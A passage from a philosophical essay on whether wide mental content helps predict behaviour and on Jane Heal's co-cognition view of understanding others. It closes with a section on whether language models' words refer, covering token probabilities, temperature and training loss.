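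An observer who does not know the internal state is in a very different position. Suppose that she is watching a man on a screen, with a glass of clear liquid in front of him, and cannot tell whether he is Oscar₁ or Oscar₂. Suppose also that thirsty people who see something to drink are usually in an internal state T, and that she starts by giving T a probability of 0.2. Someone in T reaches for the glass with probability 0.9, and someone in any other state with probability 0.05. The probability that the man will reach for the glass is then

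0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

Now a friend who knows him says that he wants water and believes that the glass contains some. The observer raises the probability of T to 0.95, and the probability that he will reach for the glass becomes

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.86.

| What the observer knows | Probability that he reaches for the glass |
| --- | --- |
| Only that there is a glass in front of him | 0.22 |
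| He wants H₂O and thinks the glass contains it | 0.86 |
| He wants XYZ and thinks the glass contains it | 0.86 |
| He is in state T | 0.90 |
| He is in state T and wants H₂O | 0.90 |
| He is in state T and wants XYZ | 0.90 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Learning what the man wants almost quadruples the probability that he will reach for the glass, even though the observer knows nothing about his brain. People are nearly always in her position, so descriptions of wide content can be very useful to them. But whether the friend mentions H₂O or XYZ makes no difference, because all the useful information is in what the two descriptions have in common.

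The same reasoning applies to the automaton, with f in place of a description of its internal state. If an observer knows f and the inputs so far, learning what the machine's words are about will not help her predict the next string. It may help a good deal if she knows neither f nor the circuits.

### Narrow content

Fodor proposed narrow content to capture what the twins have in common. In his version, it is a function from surroundings to wide content. If h is the narrow content of the thought that the twins each express by saying "Water quenches thirst", then

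h(Earth) = the thought that H₂O quenches thirst
h(Twin Earth) = the thought that XYZ quenches thirst.

Both twins have h, but they live in different surroundings, so their thoughts have different wide contents.

Peter Carruthers notes that when two people each think "I am cold", one could say that their thoughts are distinct because they refer to different people. But both people follow the same rule, that "I" refers to whoever is thinking the thought. This rule is a function from thinkers to referents, and we can state it in a sentence.

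We can't do the same for "water". The description "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here and that people drink" still uses English words such as "lake" and "drink", and if a lake is a body of water, "lake" may refer to something different on Twin Earth. Most of the English words we could replace them with have the same problem. Any ordinary sentence we use to report the content of Oscar's thought will already have a wide content, so it will fit one twin better than the other. We can describe h by listing what it yields in each setting, as above, but this relies on an account of wide content.

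Stich makes a deeper objection. He thinks there must be some way to analyse an ordinary belief into an internal part and relations to outside things, but he doubts that the internal part would be a belief. The state that his ancestor shares with his twin is not true or false by itself, does not refer to anything and does not represent any state of affairs. Stich thinks this is more than enough reason to deny that it is a belief.

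Defenders of narrow content can reply that it only needs to determine what someone would be thinking in a given setting. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, also think that Fodor underplays the appeal of narrow content, because the contents of our thoughts seem to stay with us whatever causal environment we are in. But an externalist can explain this impression. If Oscar₁ moved to Twin Earth, his thoughts could still be about H₂O when he arrived, because of his long history of dealing with it.

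The difficulty of expressing narrow content is not very serious for prediction alone. The observer can say "he wants water, or whatever corresponds to it where he lives" and give the thirsty man the same probability of reaching for the glass. The difficulty is more serious for anyone who claims that people attribute narrow content to each other in everyday life, since the sentences people use have wide content.

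Williamson questions whether belief has separate internal and external parts. Magnus and Cohen describe his example, which involves tigers and "schmigers", animals that look just like tigers. In one case, tigers live in the mountains and schmigers in the jungle. A traveller has met both but remembers only the animals in the mountains, and believes that tigers growl. In another case, the animals have swapped places and the traveller remembers only those in the jungle, so she again believes that tigers growl. Combining the memories from the first case with the surroundings from the second gives a traveller who remembers only the mountains, where she met schmigers. She therefore believes that schmigers growl and has no belief about tigers.

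If believing that tigers growl consisted of an internal condition and an external one that could each be met separately, the traveller in the combined case would meet both and have the belief. She doesn't have it, so belief does not consist of two independent conditions. Magnus and Cohen reply that Fodor's account never needed them to be independent. On his account, a single representation in the traveller's head must both function as a belief and mean that tigers growl. In the combined case, the representation she still has traces back to schmigers. This reply seems right, but it also shows that we can't work out what someone believes from separate lists of what is in her head and what is in her surroundings. We also need to know which representation is connected to which animal.

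Even if narrow content makes sense, it may add nothing to explanations of behaviour. Knoll (2015) explains this worry in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*. If thinking is computation, each step depends only on the formal or "syntactic" properties of the representations involved, just as a calculator responds to the form of its symbols. One could then replace any content with another without making the explanation worse. Stich's doubts about belief suggest the same conclusion.

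Knoll accepts this for some processes, including many in early perception, but not for those open to revision in light of almost any information. For these processes, he argues, content lets psychologists identify a state independently of its relations to other states and to the outside world. For example, a birdwatcher may come to link her belief that robins eat worms with new beliefs about gardens, cats and the weather, and it helps to be able to say that she still has the same belief. But this argument gives content a role in psychology without showing that the content must be wide.

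### Describing behaviour widely

The equation for the thirsty man concerns his movements, but someone who asks why Oscar₁ is drinking water is asking about more than how his arm moves. Burge and Peacocke therefore maintain that we may describe behaviour widely, by including the things it involves. Described this way, the twins behave differently, because Oscar₁ drinks H₂O and Oscar₂ drinks XYZ, and this difference matches the difference between their thoughts.

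Suppose the observer knows the man is in state T, but thinks he is equally likely to be on either planet. If he drinks whatever he reaches for, the probability that he will drink H₂O is 0.45. If she learns that his desire is for H₂O, and assumes he has stayed on the planet where he acquired that desire, the probability rises to 0.9. So wide content can help predict wide behaviour even when the observer knows everything about the internal state.

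Wide descriptions also group movements that have little in common physically. If the glass were on the man's left, he would use different muscles, and if it were in the next room, he would stand up and walk. In each case he would be getting water. A list of movements would need an entry for every position of the glass, while "he will get the water" covers every case.

In reply, Egan argues in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) that psychologists can give a wide description of what they want to explain and still narrowly classify the states that explain it. The internal state explains why the man's arm moves as it does, and the contents of the glass explain why the liquid he drinks is H₂O. In the example, an observer who knows that the man is in T and that the glass contains H₂O already gives the probability as 0.9, and learning that he wants H₂O does not raise it.

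Egan's point is stronger when a system has moved to a new environment. If someone takes Oscar₁ to Twin Earth in his sleep and puts a glass in front of him, he will want H₂O but drink XYZ. An observer could predict the liquid correctly from his internal state and present surroundings, but not from the wide content of his desire. The same problem arises for machines. If the robin machine from Ohio has a camera and its owners ship it to a British garden, its word "robin" may at first still refer to the American bird, but what it prints will depend on the birds its camera picks up in the garden. Wide content predicts wide behaviour well only while a system stays in the kind of setting that gave it that content.

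Fodor also has an objection in principle. It is partly a matter of what the words mean that wanting water leads people to seek water, and that wanting XYZ leads them to seek XYZ. In a 1991 paper, he proposed a condition for when two causal powers are distinct, to stop such connections from showing that the twins' thoughts have different powers. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) replies that he interprets the condition inconsistently and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he wants. If so, Egan's argument is the stronger reason for keeping to internal states, since it does not need a definition of causal powers.

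### Knowledge and prediction over time

The equation also assumes that S contains every signal up to the moment of acting. Someone predicting what a person will do in an hour doesn't have all of this information yet. Williamson's best-known example relies on such a delay. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although the risk of discovery grows the longer he stays. Williamson explains this by saying that the burglar knew, when he entered, that there was a diamond in the house.

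If we say only that the burglar truly believed this, the explanation is worse. Someone might have told him that there was a diamond under the bed when the only one was in a drawer in the study. His belief that the house contained a diamond would then have been true by luck, and he would probably have given it up after looking under the bed. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a burglar who knows stays all night with probability 0.8. Suppose also that half of those who truly believe without knowing have relied on a tip like the one about the bed, and that these stay with probability 0.1, while the others stay with probability 0.8. Then

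P(stays | knows) = 0.8
P(stays | believes truly but does not know) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45.

In another of Williamson's examples, a man is about to knock at your door and you are tempted not to answer. Whether he will take offence depends on whether he will go on believing that you are in. Williamson says it is better to ask whether he knows you are in than whether he believes it, because someone who knows is less likely to change his mind when nobody answers.

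A variation shows how facts about what the man knows could help an observer predict his behaviour, even if the observer already has a complete description of his internal state. Imagine two visitors in identical internal states, each of whom believes you are in because he saw a figure at the window. One saw you, and the other saw a coat on a stand while you were in the back room. The second visitor's belief is true, but he does not know that you are in. When nobody answers, both look at the window again. The first sees you move and takes offence, while the second recognises the coat and goes home. An observer who knew only their internal states when they knocked could not have predicted this difference.

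This is a reply to Stich's remark about knowledge. Jones writes the same exam answer whether he knows it or merely believes it, because he writes it straight away and nothing intervenes. Over a longer period, the facts that distinguish knowledge from mere belief may also determine what a person comes across.

Magnus and Cohen answer that we don't need the concept of knowledge to predict whether the visitor will take offence. We can predict this just as well by saying that he has a true belief that will survive scrutiny. This may even predict better, since someone can know something on arrival and then forget it. They point out that the belief survives scrutiny before he becomes angry, so the explanation doesn't rely on anything that happens after his anger. They also think we could replace "will survive scrutiny" with the present facts that will make the belief survive.

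Williamson expects such substitutes and argues that, for any substitute not equivalent to knowledge, one can construct a case where the difference affects what happens. McGlynn (2008), in *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?*, objects that this assumes what Williamson needs to prove, because two conditions could differ without differing in their effects. On Williamson's own view, knowledge has to be "safe", meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. McGlynn imagines a burglar whose true belief is confident and does not rest on a false premise, but could easily have been false. It is hard to see why this burglar would leave the house any earlier than one who knows.

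A reader answered that there must be a reason why a belief is unsafe, and that the reason will usually make a causal difference. McGlynn replied with a case from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh. Someone drinks a glass of pure water next to a person who would have poisoned it if she had lost the lottery instead of winning it. The poison is tasteless, so the drinker could easily have believed falsely that the water was pure, but the danger changes nothing that actually happens to her. Neta and Rohrbaugh think that the drinker knows the water is pure, and conclude that knowledge need not be safe. Whether or not she knows, the danger she escaped does not help to predict what she does.

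In *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, Logins defends Williamson against objections of this kind. He adds that even if we could explain actions without appealing to knowledge, we would need it to explain other mental attitudes, including certain emotions. This may be true, but it is a weaker claim about prediction than the one Williamson's burglar example was meant to support.

These examples show that a state which depends on the environment can help predict behaviour. But knowledge is such a state whatever we think about content, and none of the examples depends on the difference between H₂O and XYZ. Stich's lizard example does involve wide content. His ancestor dips a lizard in water, sees nothing happen and begins to doubt the story. The twin's lizard dissolves, so he goes on believing it. The two men were physically identical when they heard the story. Someone who knew which liquid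 each was thinking about, and what that liquid does to lizards, could have predicted that they would soon behave differently, but so could someone who simply knew which liquid was in each bucket.

For an automaton without any element of chance, the probability that its output at some later time will be x is

P(x) = the sum of P(w) over all histories w for which f(w) = x,

where P(w) is the probability that w will be the history of inputs by then. The function f does not contain these probabilities. An observer who learns that the machine's word "robin" is about the American bird has some evidence that people in Ohio use the machine, and so some evidence about what they will type. Here too the help is indirect. If she already knew who was going to use the machine and what they were likely to ask, the content of its words would add little or nothing.

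### Warren's proposal

Someone who accepts all this may still want to say, as a causal explanation, that Oscar₁ drank because he wanted water. Warren (1999), in *Externalism and Causality*, tries to show that they can. She argues that externalism seems to conflict with causal explanation only because philosophers assume that we explain behaviour by applying a psychological theory.

A theory generalises about kinds of state, so it needs a rule for sorting states into kinds, and causal powers seem to provide the right rule. The dissertation *Explaining Ourselves* (1995) argues that we do not need this rule if we explain behaviour by simulating the other person's thinking. We can then find causes by changing what we imagine.

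For example, an observer on Earth imagines being thirsty and believing that the glass contains water, and finds herself deciding to drink. She then imagines being just as thirsty but believing that the glass contains petrol, and finds herself deciding not to drink. She concludes that Oscar₁ drank partly because he believed that the glass contained water. She has identified his belief by its wide content, without having to decide whether it is the same kind of belief as his twin's.

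This fits how we ordinarily judge such claims. If Oscar₁ had not believed the glass contained water, he would most likely have believed it was empty or held something else, and he would not have drunk. When we ask what would have happened without the belief, we don't usually imagine replacing the water in every lake on Earth with XYZ while his brain stays the same.

The proposal has two difficulties. If the observer imagines wanting water to simulate Oscar₂, she will predict his movements correctly but give his desire the wrong content. The simulation's success is therefore no evidence that wide content, rather than what the twins share, makes the difference to behaviour. Fodor could also say that his argument was about what causes behaviour, and that changing how people discover causes doesn't change the causes. Warren has a good answer if causal explanation requires only the right claims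 about what would have happened otherwise, but her proposal is incomplete if it also requires an account of what in the person produced the movement.

Arkway, in *The Simulation Theory and Explanations that 'Make Sense of Behavior'*, doubts that explanations of this sort are causal. Martin Davies, Tony Stone and Heal hold that everyday psychological explanations make sense of a person by citing the thoughts that mattered to what the person did. According to Arkway, this view assumes that human beings have cognitive mechanisms with matching structures. Warren's observer needs a similar assumption, because what would have changed her own decision is evidence about Oscar only if his mind works in much the same way as hers.

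An automaton may fail to meet this condition even if its replies are sensible. Someone who simulated Block's Aunt Bertha could predict many of the lookup-table machine's answers, and might find that Bertha would have answered differently if she had not believed that her nephew was lazy. But the machine has no belief about a nephew, and it printed its answer because that was the entry on the tape.

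## Heal's alternative to prediction as the purpose of psychological concepts

Heal thinks we use concepts such as belief and desire mainly to think and act together, not to predict behaviour in detail. This is how she resolves the conflict between prediction and wide content. Her lecture *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (1998), in O'Hear's collection, contrasts how we deal with friends and relatives with how we deal with volcanoes, fields of wheat and kitchen mixers. We try to work out what is happening inside a volcano to anticipate what it will do. Heal allows that psychiatrists, prison governors and dictators sometimes approach people this way, but she thinks most human dealings are different.

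People who talk or play together usually share a project, and each contributes something the other can take further. A speaker in a philosophical debate expects a question or an observation in return, a chess player expects a move, and a child making mud pies expects her friend to add to the game. Each predicts only the broad kind of response. Heal says that we do not predict the specific response, and that social life would be utterly boring if we did.

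In chess, the gap between the two is easy to measure. After White's first move, Black has twenty legal replies. White can be almost certain that Black will make one of them without having any idea which. If she thinks all twenty equally likely, seeing the actual move gives her

log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits

of information, whereas a reply that she had predicted with certainty would give her none. Similarly, a philosopher who could already predict everything a colleague would say about her argument would learn nothing by asking.

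A string of random words would also be hard to predict, so a useful reply must make sense when we hear it. Heal observes that discovering something usually takes more work than appreciating it once someone else has. A mathematician may follow every line of a proof that she could not have predicted. An account of how we understand other people must therefore explain how we follow their thoughts as well as how we predict them.

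### Theory theory and simulation theory

The two main accounts both began with prediction and explanation. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares theory theory with a common explanation in linguistics. Native speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, though few could state the rules. Linguists explain this by supposing that speakers have tacit knowledge of a grammar. Theory theorists likewise credit people with tacit knowledge of psychological laws.

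Davies separates several questions on which the two sides can disagree: how adults predict and explain what people do, how children acquire this ability, what mental states are, and what it takes to have concepts of them. Someone could take a mixed position, for example that we predict by simulation but need a tacit theory to have the concept of belief at all.

Robert Gordon, one of the first simulation theorists, describes predicting what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement. He imagines hearing them and asks himself, "What shall I do now?" His answer draws on his belief that only an intruder would make such a sound, and on how awful an intruder would be. He doesn't need a law about how people respond to footsteps. To predict someone else, he adjusts for relevant differences between them. Alvin Goldman argues that for this to work, the simulator has to begin in states relevantly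 like the other person's, and the same kind of process has to drive both sequences of thought. The simulator doesn't need to know how that process works.

Both philosophers appeal to an experiment with children. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. The children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Five-year-olds point to the box, but children between three and four point to the cupboard. Simulation theorists say that the younger children cannot yet imagine being someone whose beliefs differ so much from their own. Theory theorists say that they are still using an earlier psychological theory, which they replace at around four. Both accounts fit the result, and Davies judged the empirical side of the debate inconclusive.

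Heal prefers simulation partly because people's thoughts are so varied, and interact in so many ways, that a theory covering them all would be immense. A simulator needs only a mind that works sufficiently like the other person's.

Heal also mentions the "frame problem", roughly the problem of stating rules that select which of a thinker's many beliefs matter to a particular question. Researchers have found this very hard, yet theory theorists have to say that every child has tacitly solved it. This counts against their view but does not refute it, because children also tacitly master grammars that linguists find very hard to write down.

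An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) shows how the problem arises in everyday life. Someone who knows that Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. But people also recognise exceptions that the rule doesn't include. If Jimmy finds his own missing dollar in his best friend's coat, he will probably be upset. The entry suggests that we notice such exceptions by putting ourselves in Jimmy's situation.

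### Four questions about other minds

Heal does not claim that simulation is equally useful for everything we might want to know about another person. In the O'Hear lecture she distinguishes four questions.

| Question | Heal's example | What simulation contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How will her surroundings affect her mind? | She is on a fairground ride. Will she feel sick? | Something, though Heal leaves the details aside |
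| What further thoughts will her present thoughts lead to? | She has certain beliefs about the firm's cash flow. Will she think it is about to go bankrupt? | Most |
| What movements will her mental states produce? | She will hear a balloon pop behind her. Will she jump? | Nothing distinctive |
| Which mental states led to what she did? | She pulled a funny face. Was she amused? | Something, though Heal leaves the details aside |

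Working back from behaviour to its mental causes is difficult on any theory, because the same behaviour always has many possible explanations. A woman who raises her arm at an auction may be bidding, waving to a friend or stretching. Even someone who knew all the laws of psychology would have to think of these explanations and choose between them. Heal warns that simulation does not let us skip this work, and she rejects the idea that we can simply tune in to other people's minds.

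Heal's own account focuses on how one thought leads to another. The woman's beliefs about the firm's cash flow may give her a good reason to expect bankruptcy, and anyone who understands cash flow can see that they do.

### Following someone's reasoning

Heal later called this kind of understanding "co-cognition". Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-Cognition*, quote her remark that the term is "just a fancy name" for thinking about the same subject matter. Suppose that Maria believes p₁, …, pₙ and is wondering whether q. A friend who shares these beliefs can find out what she is likely to conclude by asking himself whether q is true. If he does not share them, he asks instead:

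If it were the case that p₁, …, pₙ, would it be the case that q?

If the answer seems to be yes, he expects Maria to believe q.

For example, Maria and Ben are walking in the hills at 3.30 in the afternoon. The summit is another hour away, and the walk down to the village takes two hours. Maria believes that the last bus leaves the village at 6.00. Ben has seen a new timetable and knows that it leaves at 7.00. To work out what Maria will conclude, he supposes that the last bus leaves at 6.00. They would reach the summit at 4.30 and the village at 6.30, half an hour too late. So he expects Maria to think that they cannot climb to the summit and still catch the bus, although he thinks they would have half an hour to spare.

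Ben relies here almost entirely on his knowledge of hills and buses. He also needs a little psychology, for example that Maria wants to get home and that people tend to act on their beliefs and desires, but he does not need a law about what people conclude when they believe that a bus leaves at six.

Ben also learns how to help Maria by following her reasoning. He can see that her arithmetic is right and her timetable is wrong, so he tells her about the new one. Someone who could predict her every word, but did not know what the words were about, would not know that she needed correcting.

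Maria might also suggest walking down the other side of the hill to a railway station. Ben could not have predicted this, because the station had not occurred to him. But he sees at once why she suggests it, and he can start working out whether they have time.

On Heal's account, Maria's thoughts do not merely follow one another, because she takes missing the bus as a reason to turn back and reaches her conclusion on that basis. Heal thinks many emotions and decisions have the same structure. Someone afraid of a dog, for example, may see it as dangerous in light of her belief that it bites. Understanding a person "from the inside" means seeing how things look from her point of view, including where she believes she is and what she believes she can do, and seeing how some of her thoughts justify others.

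### Where the method stops

Now suppose that Maria has drunk several glasses of whisky on the way up. She might get the sum wrong, stop caring about the bus or decide that the driver will wait for her. Ben can't work out which by thinking about the timetable, because having drunk whisky doesn't give Maria a reason to do any of these things. He needs to know how alcohol affects people, or Maria in particular.

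Ben could drink the same amount and see what he concluded, but he would only be experimenting on himself. Heal makes a similar point about a drug for lowering cholesterol. Someone might predict its effect on another person by taking a dose herself and observing the result, but this would give her no special insight into how the drug worked. For the same reason, Heal thinks that using part of one's own mind as a test device does not amount to understanding someone from the inside.

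The method also fails if the other mind does not share our view of what counts as a reason. If a creature came to believe whatever it had heard on three successive Tuesdays, we could learn this rule and predict its beliefs, but thinking about the subject matter of those beliefs would not help us.

Heal thinks we assume that other people are not like this. When someone says something odd, we first look for an interpretation that makes sense of it. If it still looks like a mistake, we look for something that would excuse it, such as a misleading analogy or a false assumption. She does not claim that people are especially rational. She compares reasoning with eyesight, which is limited and prone to illusions, but reliable enough for us to discover those illusions and allow for them.

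### The collapse argument

By Davies's definition, the spare heart that Heal imagines gives its owner a tacit theory of hearts. If Ben predicts Maria's conclusions by running his own reasoning "off-line", so that the results do not affect what he believes or does, his mind is a working model of hers, just as the spare heart is a working model of other hearts. The definition then implies that Ben is using a tacit theory too, which makes simulation theory a version of its rival.

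Davies suggests a way out, which is for Ben to simulate Maria's belief by imagining that the bus leaves at six, rather than "I believe that the bus leaves at six". The process then leads from one thought about buses to another, so it does not embody any principles about beliefs. Heal replies that this describes only the middle of the process. Ben starts from the thought that Maria believes the bus leaves at six and ends with the thought that she will want to turn back. Both thoughts are about Maria's mind, and the pattern that leads from the first kind of thought to the second is enough for a tacit theory on Davies's definition.

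One could change the definition of a theory. Stich and Nichols count information as a theory only if a person stores it outside the system she uses for her own practical reasoning. By this standard, someone who predicts others using her only mind has no theory, but someone who carries a second mind to experiment on has one. Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind depends on this difference. She finds it more promising to require that a theory consist of sentence-like parts, but the brain might be a tangled network that fits neither description clearly.

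Heal therefore makes a claim about the abilities of whole people, whereas off-line simulation is a hypothesis about mechanisms in the brain. She holds that the ability to think about someone's thought that p is an extension of the ability to think about whether p. Her opponent holds that the two abilities are separate, as riding a bicycle is separate from extracting square roots. The collapse argument doesn't work against her claim, because no definition of tacit knowledge could show that the abilities are separate if one is an extension of the other.

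She supports this with an example about thinking of possibilities. Scientists might find that one area of Ben's brain is active when he thinks that the bus has gone, and another when he considers what would happen if it had. Nobody would conclude that he had two theories of buses, one for actual buses and one for merely possible ones.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks we could understand beliefs about buses while knowing nothing about buses. It is a weaker answer to a psychologist who wants to know what happens inside Ben when he works out what Maria will think. The psychologist could accept Heal's claim about abilities and still look for a tacit theory among the mechanisms that give Ben those abilities.

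### Lottery tickets and rational links

Stich and Nichols argue against simulation theory by citing cases in which people predict one another badly. The best known is a study by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which some people picked their own lottery tickets and others had no choice. When asked their price for selling the tickets, those who had chosen wanted over $8 on average, and the others wanted just under $2. According to Stich and Nichols, people asked to predict these prices do not expect the difference.

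The failure is hard for a theory of off-line simulation to explain. As Heal points out, a tacit theory that is a working model seems guaranteed to be true, provided the model is like the thing it models. If predictors imagine themselves as the buyers and their minds work the same way, they should come up with the same prices. A theory theorist can explain the failure more easily, by saying that people's tacit psychology contains no law about the effect of choosing.

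A simulation theorist might answer that a brief description of the study does not give predictors enough information to put themselves in the buyers' place. Nichols, Stich and their colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which people watched the procedure on videotape. The viewers still failed to predict the effect of choice. A simulation theorist might also answer that the predictors' own knowledge or beliefs interfered with the simulation. Nichols and Stich report that Heal agreed that such interference is unlikely to explain the results.

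Heal instead restricts simulation to rational links between contents. Let c be the chance that a ticket will win and W the size of the prize. The average value of the ticket is

V = cW,

and choosing the ticket changes neither c nor W. So having chosen it is no reason to ask more than four times as much for it. Someone who thinks only about the lottery has no way of arriving at the higher price. On Heal's view, the effect of choice belongs with the effects of whisky, as something we have to learn about by observing people.

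This restriction risks excusing any failed prediction. Nichols and Stich object that, by any plausible everyday standard of rationality, it fails to separate the cases people predict well from those they predict badly. They add that if Heal means something more technical by "rational", she has not explained what.

This objection has some force. A gambler who believes that red is due after five blacks can correctly predict that another such gambler will bet on red, although their reasoning is bad. Heal mentions in her lecture errors of inference that grip people as optical illusions do, and two people who share such an error can follow each other's reasoning. It would be better to say that co-cognition covers any links, rational or not, that a person finds convincing when she thinks about the subject. But Heal would then need a way to identify those links that does not depend on whether the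 prediction succeeds.

Nichols and Stich propose a similar correction to Heal's account of why co-cognition works. Heal says that we can understand one another's thinking because our thoughts tend to follow real connections between things. Nichols and Stich imagine two people, Pam and Sam, who share a thoroughly false religion. Pam can still work out what Sam will conclude about gods and mysterious powers, because she believes the same doctrines and reasons from them in the same way. It seems right that people need a common way of thinking to understand each other's reasoning, but that it doesn't have to be true.

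### Whether we could do without co-cognition

Heal claims that, in usual and central cases, thinking about other people's thoughts *requires* thinking about the subject matter of those thoughts. She regards this as an a priori truth, by which she means something we rely on without hesitation and without which we could not describe in any detail how we would go on thinking.

Nichols and Stich test the claim with the example of Jack, an atheist who knows almost nothing about Pam's religion. Sam tells Jack that Pam believes Sam's "kong" has been "debinating" Sam from a hostile "bekong", which is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear". Jack has no idea whether Pam believes that Sam will lose his Clear. He can work this out, still without understanding any of the religious words, after hearing more of her beliefs, including that a hostile bekong always succeeds against a person whom no kong is debinating,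 and that a kong can no longer debinate Sam.

Heal could say that Jack shares some subject matter with Pam, since he understands "unless" and "not". So Nichols and Stich add Cam, whose sect has its own logical words. Jack learns only that members who hold a belief of the form "p * q" for more than three days also come to hold one of the form "%q". He can use this rule and the sentence that expresses one of Cam's beliefs to produce a sentence that expresses another, although he understands neither sentence.

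Jack knows about as much as someone who has an automaton's input-output specification. His success shows that prediction does not require co-cognition, and to that extent Nichols and Stich are right. But although Jack knows that Cam will acquire a belief and which sentence expresses it, he does not know what Cam will believe, so he cannot agree with Cam, point out a mistake or offer help. The example therefore counts against Heal's claim about what prediction requires, but it fits her view that there is more to understanding people than predicting them.

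On a weaker reading, Heal claims only that we normally rely on co-cognition and could not manage without it. Nichols and Stich agree, but call this banal. The obvious way to predict what a colleague will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789 is to add them oneself and get 1,368. Nichols and Stich say they know of no one who has held the extreme theory theory that Heal attacks, on which knowledge of people's thoughts about a subject is independent of knowledge of the subject. That is a fair complaint about her choice of opponent, but philosophers can agree that we use our own knowledge to work out what others think and still disagree about why we want to know it.

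### Shared projects and wide content

Heal turned to that disagreement in a 2013 paper, which Gallotti (2019) describes at length in *Shared and Social Discourse*. On her view, which she calls co-cognitivism, what counts as a good psychological concept depends on the activities that people carry on together. Heal writes that much of our thinking is "done by us rather than just by me". Someone who finds out at the start of a discussion what the other person thinks wants to understand and develop his contributions, so that the two of them can reach an insight or a sensible plan. She is not aiming to predict or control what he will say.

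Heal extends the point to ethics in a later article, *On Underestimating Us*. She argues that philosophers usually treat "What should I do?" as the fundamental question about action, and that they should pay as much attention to "we" as to "I".

Co-cognitivism explains what wide content is for. Ben needs to know whether Maria is right about the bus, because if she is, he will miss it too. To find out, he has to know which bus her belief is about. He could not learn this from the belief's narrow content, which an internal duplicate of Maria on another planet would share. Heal therefore treats information about wide content as primary, and says that information about narrow content is usually "of no or marginal interest".

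Similarly, the doctor in Burge's example can correct her patient's view of his illness only if his belief is about the disease she calls arthritis. If people report thoughts to check, correct and build on one another's views of the world, we have no reason to expect them to classify thoughts by the movements they cause.

Gallotti doubts that facts about how people cooperate can support a claim about what fixes the content of their thoughts, and the doubt seems justified. Ben and Maria could plan a route to some water because they have both dealt with the same lakes and rivers, as Putnam's externalism requires, even if their community doesn't determine what their thoughts are about. Heal's account explains why we would care about socially fixed content if it exists, but we still need Burge's argument, or one like it, to establish that it does.

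Gallotti also says that Heal leaves open how people align their thinking. To explain this, he draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who suggests that the need to cooperate to find food led early humans to develop new ways of sharing their thoughts. If Tomasello is right, this supports Heal's view that psychological concepts serve joint activity, although early foragers also had a good deal to gain from predicting one another.

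Heal's examples of debates, games and courtship make prediction look less important to social life than it is. Cooperation often depends on specific predictions. If Ben and Maria agree to meet at the station at ten the next morning, Ben expects her to be there at that time. But he can predict this because he understood the agreement, and he could not have understood it without knowing which station Maria meant.

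## Whether language models' sentences have externalist content

Ben had to know which station Maria meant before he could meet her there. Someone who asks a chatbot for directions to a station relies on its words in a similar way, and this makes sense only if those words are about a station. Chatbots run on language models, which are probably the closest thing to Heal's automaton in use.

### What a language model computes

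A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), it computes the probability of each possible next token, given the tokens so far:

P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁).

This is a probabilistic input-output specification f. To produce a reply, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The history therefore includes the model's own earlier output, as it had to for the coin-tossing machine. Suppose a model gives "water" a probability of 0.6 after "The lake is full of", and a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "The lake is full of water". The probability that it finishes the sentence with "water" and a full stop is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

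The model's weights, the numbers stored in it, do not determine f by themselves. Operators also choose a "temperature", T, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Two copies of the same weights share f only if their operators use the same settings.

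Unlike the automaton in its bare description, a real model comes with a known history, a mechanism and users. Engineers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing, often trillions of words long. The usual measure of error for each token is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. A program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Engineers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies.

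The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which successive layers revise based on the surrounding tokens. Researchers can read and alter these vectors. Millière and Buckner point out that models produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, so the mechanism isn't a lookup table.

### Reference, meaning and thought

Suppose a chatbot prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain". One might claim that the word "Madrid" refers to Madrid, that the chatbot itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, or that it thinks so.

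What words refer to can differ from what the speaker means, even in people, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) illustrate in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. A doctor who wants a patient, Mary, to have her medicine points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours," not knowing that Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medicine to Jane and can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions, although the doctor meant Mary. Thought can also occur without words, as it may in a raven that guards its food from a rival.

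| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| The words refer | Where the training text came from, how the model's outputs derive from the words in it, and who uses the replies |
| The model means something by the words | Whether anything in the model works as an intention to tell somebody something |
| The model has thoughts | Whether it has internal states that carry information about the world, guide its output and can be mistaken |

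If the model means something by its words, it presumably also has thoughts, since an intention to tell someone that Madrid is the capital of Spain is a state with content. But the words could refer even if the model neither meant nor thought anything, just as the words in a field guide refer although the book has no thoughts.

### The octopus and the argument from form

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model cannot learn what words mean by training on text alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to predict their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, although it has never seen the things they write about.

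1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
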